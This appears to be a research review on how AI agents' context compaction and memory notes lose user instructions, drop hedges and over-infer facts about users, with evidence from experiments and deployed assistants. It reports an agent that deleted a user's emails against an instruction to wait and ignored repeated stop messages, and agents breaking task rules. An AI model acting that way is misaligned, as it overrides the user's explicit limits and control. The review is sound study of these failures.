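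The list contained 90.3 percent of the constraints on WildChat, 93.7 percent on Hermes Agent and 95.1 percent on OpenResearcher. Compliance rose to between 93.4 and 96.3 percent. On Hermes Agent, compliance was 96.2 percent for a model with a summary and the list, compared with 65.1 percent for a model with the complete history. Some of that gain must come from the list's position right before the user's next request.

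The test was fairly easy for the extractor because the planted constraints began with "For the rest of this session", which is almost exactly the cue it looks for. The retention score also doesn't measure how many temporary requests were added to the list. For example, the score would stay the same if Ruth's "keep it under £100", said about one hotel, became a permanent rule.

Two features of the design would especially affect preferences. The extractor adds constraints but has no step for removing them, so if Ruth later told the assistant to book whatever it liked, the old rule would stay on the list. Its instructions also exclude background facts that don't imply a rule about the assistant's behaviour. If Ruth said "I don't eat dairy after six" without giving an instruction, the extractor would have to treat her remark as a limit on which dinners the assistant should suggest.

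Models are not very good at recognising rules that aren't phrased as commands. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, rewrote 50 safety rules in four grammatical forms and asked classifiers to identify them. GPT-5.4-mini recognised every rule phrased as a command, but only 62 percent of those phrased as plain statements, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". When asked instead how much less safe the agent's actions could become without the sentence, the model caught 90 percent. A similar test might work for preferences, asking whether leaving out a remark could lead the assistant to suggest something the user doesn't want.

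Users of some products can already keep their own list. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, says that most of the material loaded at the start of a session is reloaded automatically after compaction. An instruction saved in the project's instruction file should therefore come back, while one typed in the chat survives only if the summary includes it. But the documentation describes saved instructions as "context, not enforced configuration", and Anthropic recommends using a separate mechanism, called a hook, to block an action regardless of what Claude decides. This distinction matters because a reminder did not prevent the loss of emails from the 13 inboxes.

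### Why good task scores can hide the loss

Most tests of compaction measure whether the agent still finishes its work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* compares task completion with what happens to the rules. Its experiments used stronger models than most of those in CONPACT, on tasks that take hours: reproducing the results of research papers, rebuilding existing programs from scratch, and training small language models.

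The researchers forced compaction at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens of context. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same at every setting, even though GPT-5.4 averaged 15 compactions per run at 160,000 tokens and about two at 380,000. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored only 0.38 on the research papers at 160,000 tokens, compared with about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. The study covered only a few tasks per benchmark, and the results for training language models were too noisy to support a conclusion.

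The program-rebuilding task, ProgramBench, begins with three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Although the prompt for each summary included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, an average of 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth.

| Model | Summaries missing all three rules | Summaries missing at least one | Average number of rules missing |
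|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

Part of the rise from the first summary to the thirtieth may come from the mix of models. At the lowest setting, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about five times per run and GPT-5.3-Codex nearly 28 times, so the later summaries come mostly from the models that lose more rules anyway. Losses can also build up because each summary draws on the one before it, and nothing restores a rule once it is missing.

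Zerhoudi and colleagues saw a steeper fall when they repeatedly compressed the same text. They took 20 sets of instructions that developers had written for coding agents and used Claude Code's compaction command with Claude Sonnet 4.6, halving the length each time. After one round, 53 percent of the safety rules remained, and after five rounds, 10 percent remained. This is a severe test, because five rounds left only about 3 percent of the text and the researchers cut off any output that ran over its limit before scoring it. In normal use, Claude Code would also reload many such files from disk.

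The task scores hold up because the agent can recover its progress from its files, although it cannot recover the rules from them. The score measures only the finished program, and a program built by breaking a rule can pass the same tests as one built within the rules.

The researchers illustrated this by rescoring runs on the two benchmarks where they could detect violations, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. The ordinary scores stayed within 0.07 of each task's average however often the agent compacted. The adjusted scores fell from 0.03 below that average with no compaction to 0.28 below it with 32 or more. But runs with many compactions are also longer, so the agent has more time to break a rule. A travel assistant that ignored Ruth's request to confirm first might similarly still produce an excellent itinerary with every hotel booked.

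ProgramBench has fixed rules and no user who interrupts, so a more realistic test used 44 coding sessions between real people and Claude Code, from the SWE-chat collection. A language model extracted 269 constraints that the users had stated, and a second model judged that 81 percent were recoverable from the next summary. The summaries lost 6.2 percent of the requirements about what to build, 35.9 percent of the instructions about how to work, and 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone. The roughly sixfold difference between the first two rates is based on small numbers, about 6 of 96 requirements and 14 of 39 instructions, but another judge model from a different company found the same broad pattern.

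### Do agents break the rules they lose?

In the inbox experiment, an agent without the instruction deleted emails more than four times as often as one that still had it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found differences in the same direction, but its evidence is much weaker. On ProgramBench, agents broke a rule 0.6 percent of the time after a summary had lost it (23 of 3,940) and 0.3 percent of the time after a summary had kept it (3 of 1,040). In the SWE-chat sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 lost rules that came up again, and 26 of the 137 that the summary had kept. Either difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers don't claim that losing a rule caused the violations.

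In 10 of the 12 runs where Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule, it did so before the first compaction, while the rule was still in its context. This timing is also hard to explain by forgetting alone.

I don't expect the effects in the two experiments to be the same size, because the inbox agent could break its instruction at any moment, while most ProgramBench rules rarely came up.

 Half of the constraints lost in the SWE-chat sessions never became relevant again.

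### Summaries that add or reverse something

Retention scores count what a summary leaves out, but a summary can also add rules. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, found that two small open-weight models invented or overstated a restriction in 1.2 and 2.4 percent of their summaries, and falsely claimed a permission in 0.1 and 1.3 percent. These errors are much rarer than omissions, but a false permission can be worse because the agent reads it as its own record that someone approved the action.

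A summary can also reverse a decision. *Wait...what was I doing?* replays one coding session in which the agent had chosen a solution but had not started building it when the session was compacted. With the full history, the agent pursued that solution in all 15 runs. With Pi's default summary, it did so in 13 of 35. The decision was in the agent's private reasoning, which the summariser couldn't see, and 26 of the 35 summaries stated flatly that the approach was impossible. Some agents then cited this as their own finding. This is a single case, and the decision was the agent's rather than the user's, but a yes-or-no check for planted instructions would not have caught the error.

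### Why the loss rates differ

The published figures range from almost total loss to about one constraint in five.

| Study | Who wrote the summary | What it had to keep | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Open-weight models | Planted constraints | 9% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | Planted constraints | 50% |
| Wang and colleagues | Open-weight models | Constraints from GitHub issues | 21–29% |
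| *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* | Claude Opus 4.6 and two GPT models | Three ProgramBench rules | 69% in the first summary, 36% in the tenth |
| *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* | Claude Code | Constraints from real users | 81% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Safety rules in instruction files | 53% after one round, 10% after five |

The choice of model accounts for a lot of this. On ProgramBench, with the same prompt and rules, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 83 percent and GPT-5.3-Codex kept 9 percent. The prompt also matters, as GPT-5.4-mini's results on OpenResearcher show. The history matters too. CONPACT usually puts a constraint at the very beginning, where it is most likely to be lost, and often surrounds it with unrelated conversations.

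The studies also count different things. More than a third of the SWE-chat constraints describe a feature to build, which a summary has to mention if the work is to continue. The share kept falls from 81 to 64 percent when we count only SWE-chat's instructions about how to work. CONPACT excludes the task itself and tests only the rules that accompany it. The judging standards differed too, since a SWE-chat summary could pass by clearly implying a constraint, while the ProgramBench judge required an explicit statement.

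*Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of a model's summary and the information it retains vary substantially from run to run as the context grows. A single test of one session is therefore weak evidence of how reliably a system keeps instructions.

Although the rates differ, instructions about how to work did worst on average in CONPACT and were among the worst in the SWE-chat analysis. CONPACT and the ProgramBench runs also show that a prompt asking for the user's constraints doesn't reliably preserve them. This is probably because a summariser records what the next stage of the task requires, and an agent can continue without knowing that it was supposed to ask first.

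## Experiments on hedged remarks and unsupported inferences

A summary can also contain more than the user said. It may drop the doubt from a remark, as when Ruth's "might go vegetarian" becomes "vegetarian", or add an inference her remarks don't support, such as "lactose intolerant".

### How a passing remark becomes a dated fact

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested what memory systems store from a casual remark about a colleague's access rights. In one version, the speaker complains about a broken coffee machine and adds that Alice "made admin last Friday". Mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." LangMem, LangChain's memory library, stored "Alice was promoted to admin last week." Both systems turned all five versions of the remark into plain statements like these. A control system kept the original tone because it stored each message verbatim with its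 speaker.

Kwon then tried four different models as Mem0's summariser. Each removed all signs of doubt from at least four of the five remarks, so the choice of model made little difference.

This is weaker evidence of lost doubt than it appears, because none of the five remarks contains a word like "probably" or "might". One begins "Just confirming", and a plain note seems a fair summary of it. The systems mainly dropped the speaker and the casual tone. The control was also bound to get a perfect score, because the scoring treated a speaker label as proof that the source had survived.

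Tests with openly doubtful remarks are more informative. Kwon gave Zep, which stores facts as a graph, remarks about twelve people. Zep turned "rumor has it" remarks into flat facts in 11 of 12 cases, though it also kept the original message. It never did this with "probably an admin". In *FACTWASH*, Kwon ran version 2.0.7 of Mem0 on ten pieces of hedged hearsay. Mem0 stored eight entries, and the checker flagged five of them for losing doubt or a source. For example, a rumour that Alice had admin access "after the reorg" became a statement that she "was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026", which dropped the hedge and added an unsupported date. The checker also flagged one of five entries from firmly sourced statements, so a flag is not proof of an error.

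Kwon wrote all of these tests, but a separate team found the same problem on a larger scale. *When Memory Becomes Authority* used 350 pairs of conversations. In each pair, the user made a claim directly in one conversation, while in the other the same claim came from a source that couldn't speak for the user, such as a third party's report or a suggestion from the assistant that the user ignored. *HaluMem*'s false-memory resistance also covers ignored suggestions from the assistant.

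The team combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions, five of them adapted from real products, with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model stored at least one such claim as the user's own fact, preference or decision. The remaining combination stored none of the claims. On average, the models left out 74.0 percent of the claims, kept 8.2 percent with their source and stored 17.8 percent as if the user had endorsed them. When a model kept a claim, it removed the source about two thirds of the time.

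### A note that was true when the system wrote it

A confident note can cause trouble even if the original remark was correct. In another of Kwon's experiments, someone mentions early in a conversation that Alice is an admin, and the conversation moves on. Alice later loses her admin rights. An access agent, a model that decides whether to grant a request, deny it or escalate it to a person, then receives the stored note.

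When the same conversation included the correction, both Mem0 and LangMem recorded it, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened outside the conversations the memory system processed, the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests (69 percent) with Mem0's notes and 12 of 16 (75 percent) with LangMem's. Each condition had only four conversations, and one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, made all the decisions.

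A summariser cannot record a change that was not in its input, so the entry is out of date rather than wrongly written. It can, however, record when a fact was true. Kwon writes that the stored fact "carries no trace of its age", but Mem0's published entry includes the date of the promotion, and the agent granted the requests anyway. LangMem's entry contains "last week", which is worse than no date because someone reading it in December would take it to mean late November.

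### Confident wording counts for more than the source

A summariser that rewrites "a user mentioned that Alice might be an admin" as "Alice is an admin" removes the doubt and the source. Kwon tested which of the two affects the model that reads the note by putting different versions of the claim directly into the access agent's input. Alice was actually a viewer, the lowest of four access levels. The table shows what percentage of 72 requests each model wrongly granted.

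| What the note contained | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is an admin | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| A user states that she is | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| An official record lists her as one | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| She is probably an admin | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| Rumour has it that she is | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
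| Recorded as an admin but never verified | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The repeated 81 percent comes from the mix of requests, so the differences between rows matter more than the figure. Naming a source changed the results very little, except for Claude Haiku 4.5 when the source was a user, but expressing doubt changed them a lot. When Alice was an admin and the note confidently described her as a viewer, all three models that Kwon tested denied every legitimate request, so the agents were not simply inclined to approve requests. The agents also acted on false memories that someone had planted deliberately.

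Some expressions of doubt had no effect. Four of the five models treated "reportedly an admin" exactly like a plain statement. Kwon read the models' explanations for granting these requests. GPT-4o-mini and Llama never mentioned the doubt, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in 18 of 19 cases and granted the request anyway. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, wrongly granted only 5 percent of requests across the three hearsay wordings, so newer assistants may do better.

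Ruth said she "might" go vegetarian, and "might" is among the hedges that the models took most seriously. Wrong grants averaged 13 percent or less for "probably", "may" and "might" together. But the access agent was instructed to escalate if it couldn't reliably determine someone's access level. An assistant choosing a dinner recipe has no such instructions and much less is at stake, so it may act on "might go vegetarian" more readily than these results suggest.

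### Why a warning is not enough

If a system can't restore the lost doubt, it could attach a warning to the note. Kwon tested a label marking the information as unverified. Without the label, each model wrongly granted 77 percent of requests in this test. The label cut the rate to 18 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 33 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only to 71 percent for Llama, and it didn't change the rate for GPT-4o-mini or Qwen.

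Kwon's explanation is that a model can ignore the label and act on the sentence beside it, which is still worded with full confidence. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the similar wording in the last row of the table stopped almost every wrong grant. Small differences in phrasing evidently affect how often a model makes wrong grants.

When the note was correct, the label also led Claude Haiku 4.5 to escalate 74 percent of requests needlessly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to escalate 42 percent, while Qwen escalated none.

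In the access test, a direct order not to trust the note stopped all the wrong grants, but it also made every model escalate every request when the note was correct. This follows almost directly from the set-up, because the order required the agent to escalate any decision that depended on the note, and the agent had no other information about Alice. An assistant under a similar order would have to ask Ruth about dairy every time she wanted a recipe.

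Kwon then gave three of the models a staff directory to check the note against. They decided every request correctly and escalated none. They did equally well without the order to distrust the note, so the improvement came from the directory. But Kwon designed the directory to be correct, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when it is also out of date.

No directory lists Ruth's tastes, so the assistant would have to check her original message or ask her. The message would show that she said "might", but only Ruth could tell the assistant that she has since changed her mind.

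*When Memory Becomes Authority* also compared warnings with more specific labels, using seven newer models. The first column below shows how often the agent took an action the user had not authorised. The second shows how often it completed the same action when the user had authorised it.

| What the agent received | Unauthorised actions | Authorised actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
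| Claim with its source in the sentence | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim with a general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Claim with a correct label for what its source could authorise | 5.8% | 53.9% |

The general warning roughly halved both good and bad actions, much as Kwon's instruction to distrust the note stopped both. The labels worked far better, probably because they differed from note to note. The same warning on every note can't help a model distinguish Ruth's own request from the assistant's suggestion.

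The researchers also tested a complete system in which a model assigned the labels. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9 percent to zero, while the share of authorised actions completed stayed at about 40 percent. Labels didn't fix the two problems that kept this share low: the summariser stored only 256 of the 350 authorised claims, and the agent then completed the action in only 140 cases.

### Writing the doubt into the note

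Telling the summariser to preserve uncertainty reduced errors in two experiments. Kwon added an instruction to preserve hedges and attributions and never to "upgrade a tentative claim into a settled fact". On hedged hearsay, wrong grants fell from 45 to 10 percent and escalations rose from 35 to 70 percent. Statements that were originally confident stayed confident, so the agent could still act on them. *When Memory Becomes Authority* marked one claim that the summariser had to store. Without guidance about sources, the models stored 55.8 percent of the unauthorised claims as the user's own. An instruction to record who made the claim, the uncertainty and any endorsement cut this to 9.9 percent.

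How the summariser writes the doubt matters too, because a later summary may shorten the note again. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote sixty claims in two forms. One put the source and the uncertainty in brackets after the claim, and the other put them in labelled fields. For Ruth, the labelled version might be:

- **Claim:** will go vegetarian next year
- **Source:** Ruth
- **Certainty:** undecided

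A model then condensed eight notes into 25 words or, in a stricter version, 12. A second model, given only the result, judged whether the claim was still presented as uncertain or attributed to someone. When Claude Haiku 4.5 did the condensing, the uncertainty or attribution was kept for 30.3 percent of the labelled notes and 14.4 percent of the bracketed ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1 and 40.8 percent.

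Kwon repeated the Haiku test with sixty new claims, after publishing a prediction and a rule for judging it. The gap was almost the same, at 28.6 versus 13.1 percent. An earlier version with only ten claims had found no clear difference, which shows how much small tests can mislead.

Making the bracketed aside longer didn't help. Stating the source and the uncertainty in full sentences worked about as well as using labelled fields, so the labels may not be essential. Labelled fields worked worst when two sources disagreed, because the form had space for only one source. Even with labelled fields, most notes still lost their uncertainty on Haiku, often because the whole claim disappeared.

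Much of the evidence on how summaries lose doubt therefore comes from one independent researcher, who also wrote *FACTWASH* and *Reclaim Evaluation*. Most of the scenarios are small and constructed, and Kwon notes that they don't measure how often the problem occurs in real use. They also concern access rights, where one stored value decides the outcome. Ruth's tastes usually influence a reply without determining it, so a wrongly confident note about them would probably do less harm and be harder to notice.

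Wrong, invented or inferred claims may be a more common fault in stored notes than lost doubt. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon labelled 101 memory entries that a model had written from old business emails. Of the 29 bad entries, only 2 had lost doubt or some other limit on the claim. The other 27 contained wrong, invented or inferred claims. One entry, "Lynn works with Steve in logistics", came from an email that asked Lynn and Steve whether logistics could build a report. In conversations that Kwon had written to contain hearsay, 11 of 20 bad entries had lost doubt or a similar limit. Kwon was the only labeller and gave the same label just 70 percent of the time on a second pass, so the contrast between the two sets is more reliable than the exact figures.

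### Claims about users that go beyond the evidence

Sun and colleagues studied this kind of over-inference in twelve models. They created 150 fictional users and gave each model only three facts about each one. One user, Alex, works as a software engineer at a startup in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over his coffee. The models then did six tasks for each user: write a dating profile, plan a weekend away, write a letter of recommendation, choose a birthday gift, describe the user's home and suggest what stresses them most.

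An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.7, broke the replies into 143,616 claims about the users and sorted them into four categories.

| Category | Meaning | Example | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates what the user said | Enjoys climbing, after an "amazing" climbing trip | 25.9% |
| Reasonable | Adds one common-sense step | Might be a night owl, after watching anime until 4 am | 32.5% |
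| Stereotype | Relies on the user's job or group | Has a modern, functional apartment, because he is an engineer | 10.5% |
| Fabricated | Has no support in the evidence | Wants to meet someone who shares his passion for adventure | 31.1% |

The over-inference rate combines the last two categories. It ranged from 35.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7 percent for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. These figures leave out reasonable inferences. If we count everything the users didn't say, the range is 69 to 76 percent.

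A human annotator, who couldn't see the judge's labels, checked 400 claims and agreed with the judge 95 percent of the time on whether a claim was an over-inference. Only one person annotated the claims, so we don't know how often two people would agree, and people can easily disagree about whether an inference is reasonable or a stereotype.

Much of the over-inference came from the tasks themselves. The rate was 27 percent for choosing a gift, where a model can build on a stated hobby, and 58 percent for describing the user's home. The home prompt asked what the model *thought* the home looked like, so the model could hardly answer without guessing. The judge was also told not to treat the user's request as evidence, so Alex's wish to meet someone counted as fabricated even though the request was for a dating profile. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the rate an upper bound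 for tasks that assume something about the user.

The rate also doesn't describe the contents of a memory store, because the judge examined replies, not notes. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to list what they could infer and give reasons, the judge marked only 0.7 to 4.6 percent of the answers as incorrect. Incorrectness may be a different standard from over-inference, but summarising is closer to listing facts than to writing a dating profile.

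In a small pilot, each model kept a profile of two users over eight rounds of conversation. By the end, GPT-5.5's profiles averaged 125 inferred attributes and GPT-5.4-nano's averaged 15. GPT-5.5 removed only 0.4 percent of its entries per round. It kept the entry "urban professional lifestyle" even after one user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

The profile form had fields for personality traits and predictions, and the instructions were to keep old entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. Both choices encourage long lists of inferences. The pilot didn't measure how many of these were unsupported, but it does show that a model may keep a doubtful inference when later evidence points against it.

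### Asking a model to check its own claims

A model's labels for which of its own claims are unsupported can differ widely from a judge's. Sun and colleagues had each model classify the claims in its own replies, using the same four categories as the judge. Qwen3-8B's labels gave the lowest rate of over-inference, 13.0 percent, but the judge put it at 48.7 percent, the highest of all the models. Kimi K2.5's labels gave the highest rate, 58.2 percent, while the judge put it at 43.1 percent.

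Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between the two rates was −0.60, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly opposite. Sun and colleagues call this finding exploratory. The 95 percent interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no relationship. The correlation also depends heavily on two models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, and weakens to about −0.33 without them.

This is probably because some models apply the categories more strictly than others. A lenient model labels most of its guesses reasonable, so it reports little over-inference however much it guesses. A low number of reported unsupported claims about users is therefore a poor reason to choose a model.

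Self-checking was more useful for comparing replies from the same model. For nine of the twelve models, when a model's self-check found more over-inference than usual in a reply, the judge was fairly likely to rate that reply worse than usual too. A memory system could use such a check to decide which of its own notes to review first. For Qwen3-8B, however, the check was only slightly better than chance.

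### When an inference helps the user

Not every inference is a mistake. OpenAI's example of suggesting local options to someone who lives near San Francisco seems helpful. If an assistant never inferred anything, Ruth would have to spell out every consequence of what she told it.

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that drew inferences from people's ChatGPT histories. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences from their own histories and judged 77 percent to be accurate. That is much better than one might expect from the over-inference rates, but the tool had a whole chat history to work from instead of three facts.

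The two studies also tested different things. Sun and colleagues' judge checked whether the evidence supported a claim, while the participants judged whether it was true. A claim can be true without support. Ruth may love boutique hotels, but her silence when the assistant suggested them is no evidence that she does. Storing "likes boutique hotels" would be an invention even if it were true, and the next guess made this way could easily be wrong.

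Participants also saw little use in the system having 23 of the 166 inferences they had rated accurate. One person, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, didn't want it to remember anything about family. Another 22 inferences were both inaccurate and uncomfortable. In one case, the tool treated a detail from a job description that a participant had pasted in as a fact about them. Another participant objected, "I only asked you one time," when the tool treated a single request as a habit.

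These percentages don't describe a typical chat history, because participants chose about half of the inferences and the tool selected the rest after scoring them as especially sensitive. People may also accept a vague description of themselves as accurate because it would fit almost anyone.

An inference can do more harm if the assistant stores it than if it uses it once. If Ruth asks for an evening dessert, suggesting one made with oat milk is a sensible use of her dairy rule, and she can turn it down. If the assistant stores "lactose intolerant", it will later treat the guess as something she said, and it may stop suggesting yoghurt for breakfast.

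Sun and colleagues recommend marking each stored claim as stated by the user, inferred from specific evidence, or unsupported, but they didn't test this. The results in *When Memory Becomes Authority* suggest that models can act on labels like these, although the labels in that paper recorded who had made a claim, not how well the evidence supported it. A link to the evidence would also let Ruth see that "lactose intolerant" came from one remark about evenings, and correct it.

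## What deployed assistants show

Ruth and most of the users in the experiments so far are invented. There is much less evidence from real users. It includes one well-known accident, one study of memory entries that ChatGPT users donated to researchers, and the companies' descriptions of what users can see and change.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs an AI alignment team at Meta, asked the open-source assistant OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". OpenClaw started deleting emails anyway. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, and she had to run to the Mac mini to stop it.

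Yue blamed compaction. She wrote that the same approach had been working well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction: "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction".

A screenshot of the session partly fits her explanation. It shows a comment beside one of the agent's commands that describes trashing everything older than 15 February that isn't on a "keep list". The agent still had a goal and some idea of what to spare, but it acted as if nobody had told it to wait. Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, which was based on this incident, shows that compaction can cause this behaviour, but not that it did so here.

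The explanation of the cause still rests on Yue's own account. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile*, a review of the public record, says there are no public session logs, no full transcript and no post-mortem from OpenClaw's developers. According to the same review, Yue said she had also encouraged the agent to be proactive. If so, that instruction may have conflicted with her instruction to wait, whether or not the summary kept both.

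The loss of Yue's first instruction also can't explain why the agent ignored the new messages she sent afterwards. In the screenshot, she types "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", all within about three minutes, but the agent keeps running commands. Perhaps OpenClaw didn't read new messages until it had finished what it was doing, but without the logs this is a guess.

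The incident shows that an assistant with permission to act can ignore a clear instruction to wait, even when the user is an expert. We can't estimate from one incident how often this happens. We know about Yue's uneventful test runs only because she mentioned them while describing the run that went wrong. Other users may have lost the same kind of instruction and never noticed, because their agent happened to ask first anyway.

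### 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users

The best evidence about ordinary use comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026), which studied data from 80 regular ChatGPT users recruited through Prolific, a platform for finding research participants. The participants used their right under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to get a copy of the data held on them, and then donated their ChatGPT histories. The study reached the news in October 2026, under headlines such as Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026).

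ChatGPT updated its saved memories with an internal tool called "bio", which left a record of each change in the conversation. The team searched for these records and traced each one to the user message that had triggered it. They found 2,050 entries in 1,058 conversations from 65 of the 80 participants.

Users explicitly requested only 84 entries, or 4 percent, and ChatGPT created the rest unprompted. To separate the two groups, the team searched the users' messages for terms such as "remember", "save" and "add to memory". The terms listed in the paper are all English, and most participants were in Europe, so the search may have missed some requests. Even if it missed as many as it found, ChatGPT would still have created more than 90 percent of the entries unprompted.

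The most widely repeated finding is that 52 percent of entries contained psychological information, though this was often less intrusive than it sounds. GPT-4o sorted the entries into seven categories of mental state, and 73 percent of the psychological entries fell under "desires", which the team defines as preferences, wishes, aspirations or goals. "Prefers window seats" would count. The categories cover what an entry is about, whether or not ChatGPT inferred it, so the 52 percent figure does not measure how often ChatGPT made psychological inferences. About 38 percent of all entries (781 of 2,050) recorded a desire, which is the closest available figure to a count of stored preferences in real use.

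### Were the entries true to the conversations?

The team did check the entries against what users had written. GPT-4o rated how well each one followed from the user's history:

| Rating | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Directly stated, paraphrased or summarised | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

Two of the researchers rated a sample of 50 and agreed with GPT-4o about 94 percent of the time.

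These results are better than one might expect from the experiments on invented users. One participant asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana", which GPT-4o rated as weakly supported. It's a reasonable guess, though the participant could have been making a playlist for someone else. Another participant asked ChatGPT to give someone, apparently a fictional character, a more interesting occupation. The stored entry gave the new occupation as creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. That detail was not in the request, so ChatGPT presumably supplied it.

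The bottom 4 percent is only a rough count of invented entries. The judge had no access to uploaded files, so it marked a participant's name as unsupported when ChatGPT had probably taken it from an attached document. It also checked entries only against the user's messages and earlier memories, not the assistant's replies. If Ruth had answered the suggestion of a boutique hotel with "yes, always that kind", the judge could have marked a correct entry about boutique hotels as unsupported.

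Some errors would also have gone undetected. The scale has no separate rating for a lost qualifier, so "avoids dairy" could easily pass as a summary of Ruth's rule. And because the widest comparison included entries that ChatGPT had stored earlier, a wrong entry could count as support for a later one. This probably made little difference overall, since the average rating was 4.25 out of 5 with all earlier material included and 4.11 with only the user's messages from the same conversation.

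The abstract gives a more favorable figure, that 84 percent of memories are "directly grounded in user context", and Tech Times UK also reports it as a share of entries. According to the results section, the figure is actually the average share of an entry's words that also appear somewhere in the user's history. It rises as more text is searched, and was 47 percent when only the triggering message was searched. Word overlap also can't detect a reversal. Ruth now prefers window seats, but two of the three words in "hates window seats" match her statement exactly.

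Dash and colleagues examined only conversations in which ChatGPT had changed its memory, so they could not have measured omissions with this data. Each of the 80 participants needed at least 100 conversations to qualify, so together they should have had at least 8,000. The analysis therefore left out at least 6,900 conversations, and any preferences that ChatGPT failed to record in them are missing from the data.

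The team trained other models to imitate how ChatGPT writes memories, then ran them on messages that had triggered no memory entry. These models produced a lot of information that ChatGPT hadn't stored. Most of it may not have been worth keeping, so this result doesn't give an omission rate either.

There are two more reasons for caution. The records show each entry as ChatGPT wrote it, not whether the user later corrected or deleted it. The study describes the older saved memories, which OpenAI has largely moved away from since its June 2026 redesign. The news coverage came four months after the redesign, so readers could easily have mistaken the figures for a description of the current system.

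A company's description of its assistant's memory may not match what the assistant stores. OpenAI's documentation said that ChatGPT was trained not to save sensitive information unless the user asked, but the study found health information in the memories of 35 percent of participants. GPT-4o's labels for personal data agreed with the researchers' only 73 percent of the time, so the exact figure is doubtful, but some memories clearly contained health information. In one published example, ChatGPT stored a user's weight category, symptoms and blood-sugar result after she asked whether she might have diabetes.

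### What users can inspect and correct

Anyone who wants to check their own entries depends on what the product displays. The three largest assistants differ quite a lot here.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the visible record complete? | No | Yes, according to Anthropic | Unclear |
| Can the user see where information came from? | Sources under some replies, possibly incomplete | Links to past chats that Claude finds by searching | A label on replies that used saved information, occasionally wrong |
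| What happens if the user deletes the source chat? | A separate saved memory can remain | The memory entry remains | Gemini should stop using information from that chat |

ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that the product doesn't display individually. So if Ruth doesn't see her booking rule there, she can't conclude that ChatGPT has lost it. She can type a correction or highlight a phrase and correct that. She may also see a "Don't mention this again" option, but OpenAI says this only reduces future references to the information and doesn't delete its source.

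When ChatGPT personalises a reply, it may list the chats, saved memories, files or emails that contributed. This could help a user find out why ChatGPT keeps suggesting aisle seats. But OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor, so a memory that isn't listed may still have influenced the reply.

Claude's settings appear easier to audit, because Anthropic says the topic files a user can open there cover everything Claude remembers. But the help page describes links to the original chats only when Claude searches past conversations, so Ruth could read "avoids dairy" in a topic file and still have to look for the conversation it came from.

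If the user has opted in, Claude also shows a notice each time it saves something about a sensitive topic. That seems a good time to catch a lost qualifier, because Ruth would still remember what she had just said.

Gemini users gained a comparable view only in November 2026. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the new page lets people see, edit and delete what Gemini remembers. Officially it is for adults in the US with a paid Google AI plan, though it also worked on a free account outside the US. Press descriptions differ on how much the page shows. *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) says users can check "exactly what Gemini knows about you", while *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary* (Davies, 2026) calls it a "snapshot view", which could leave things out.

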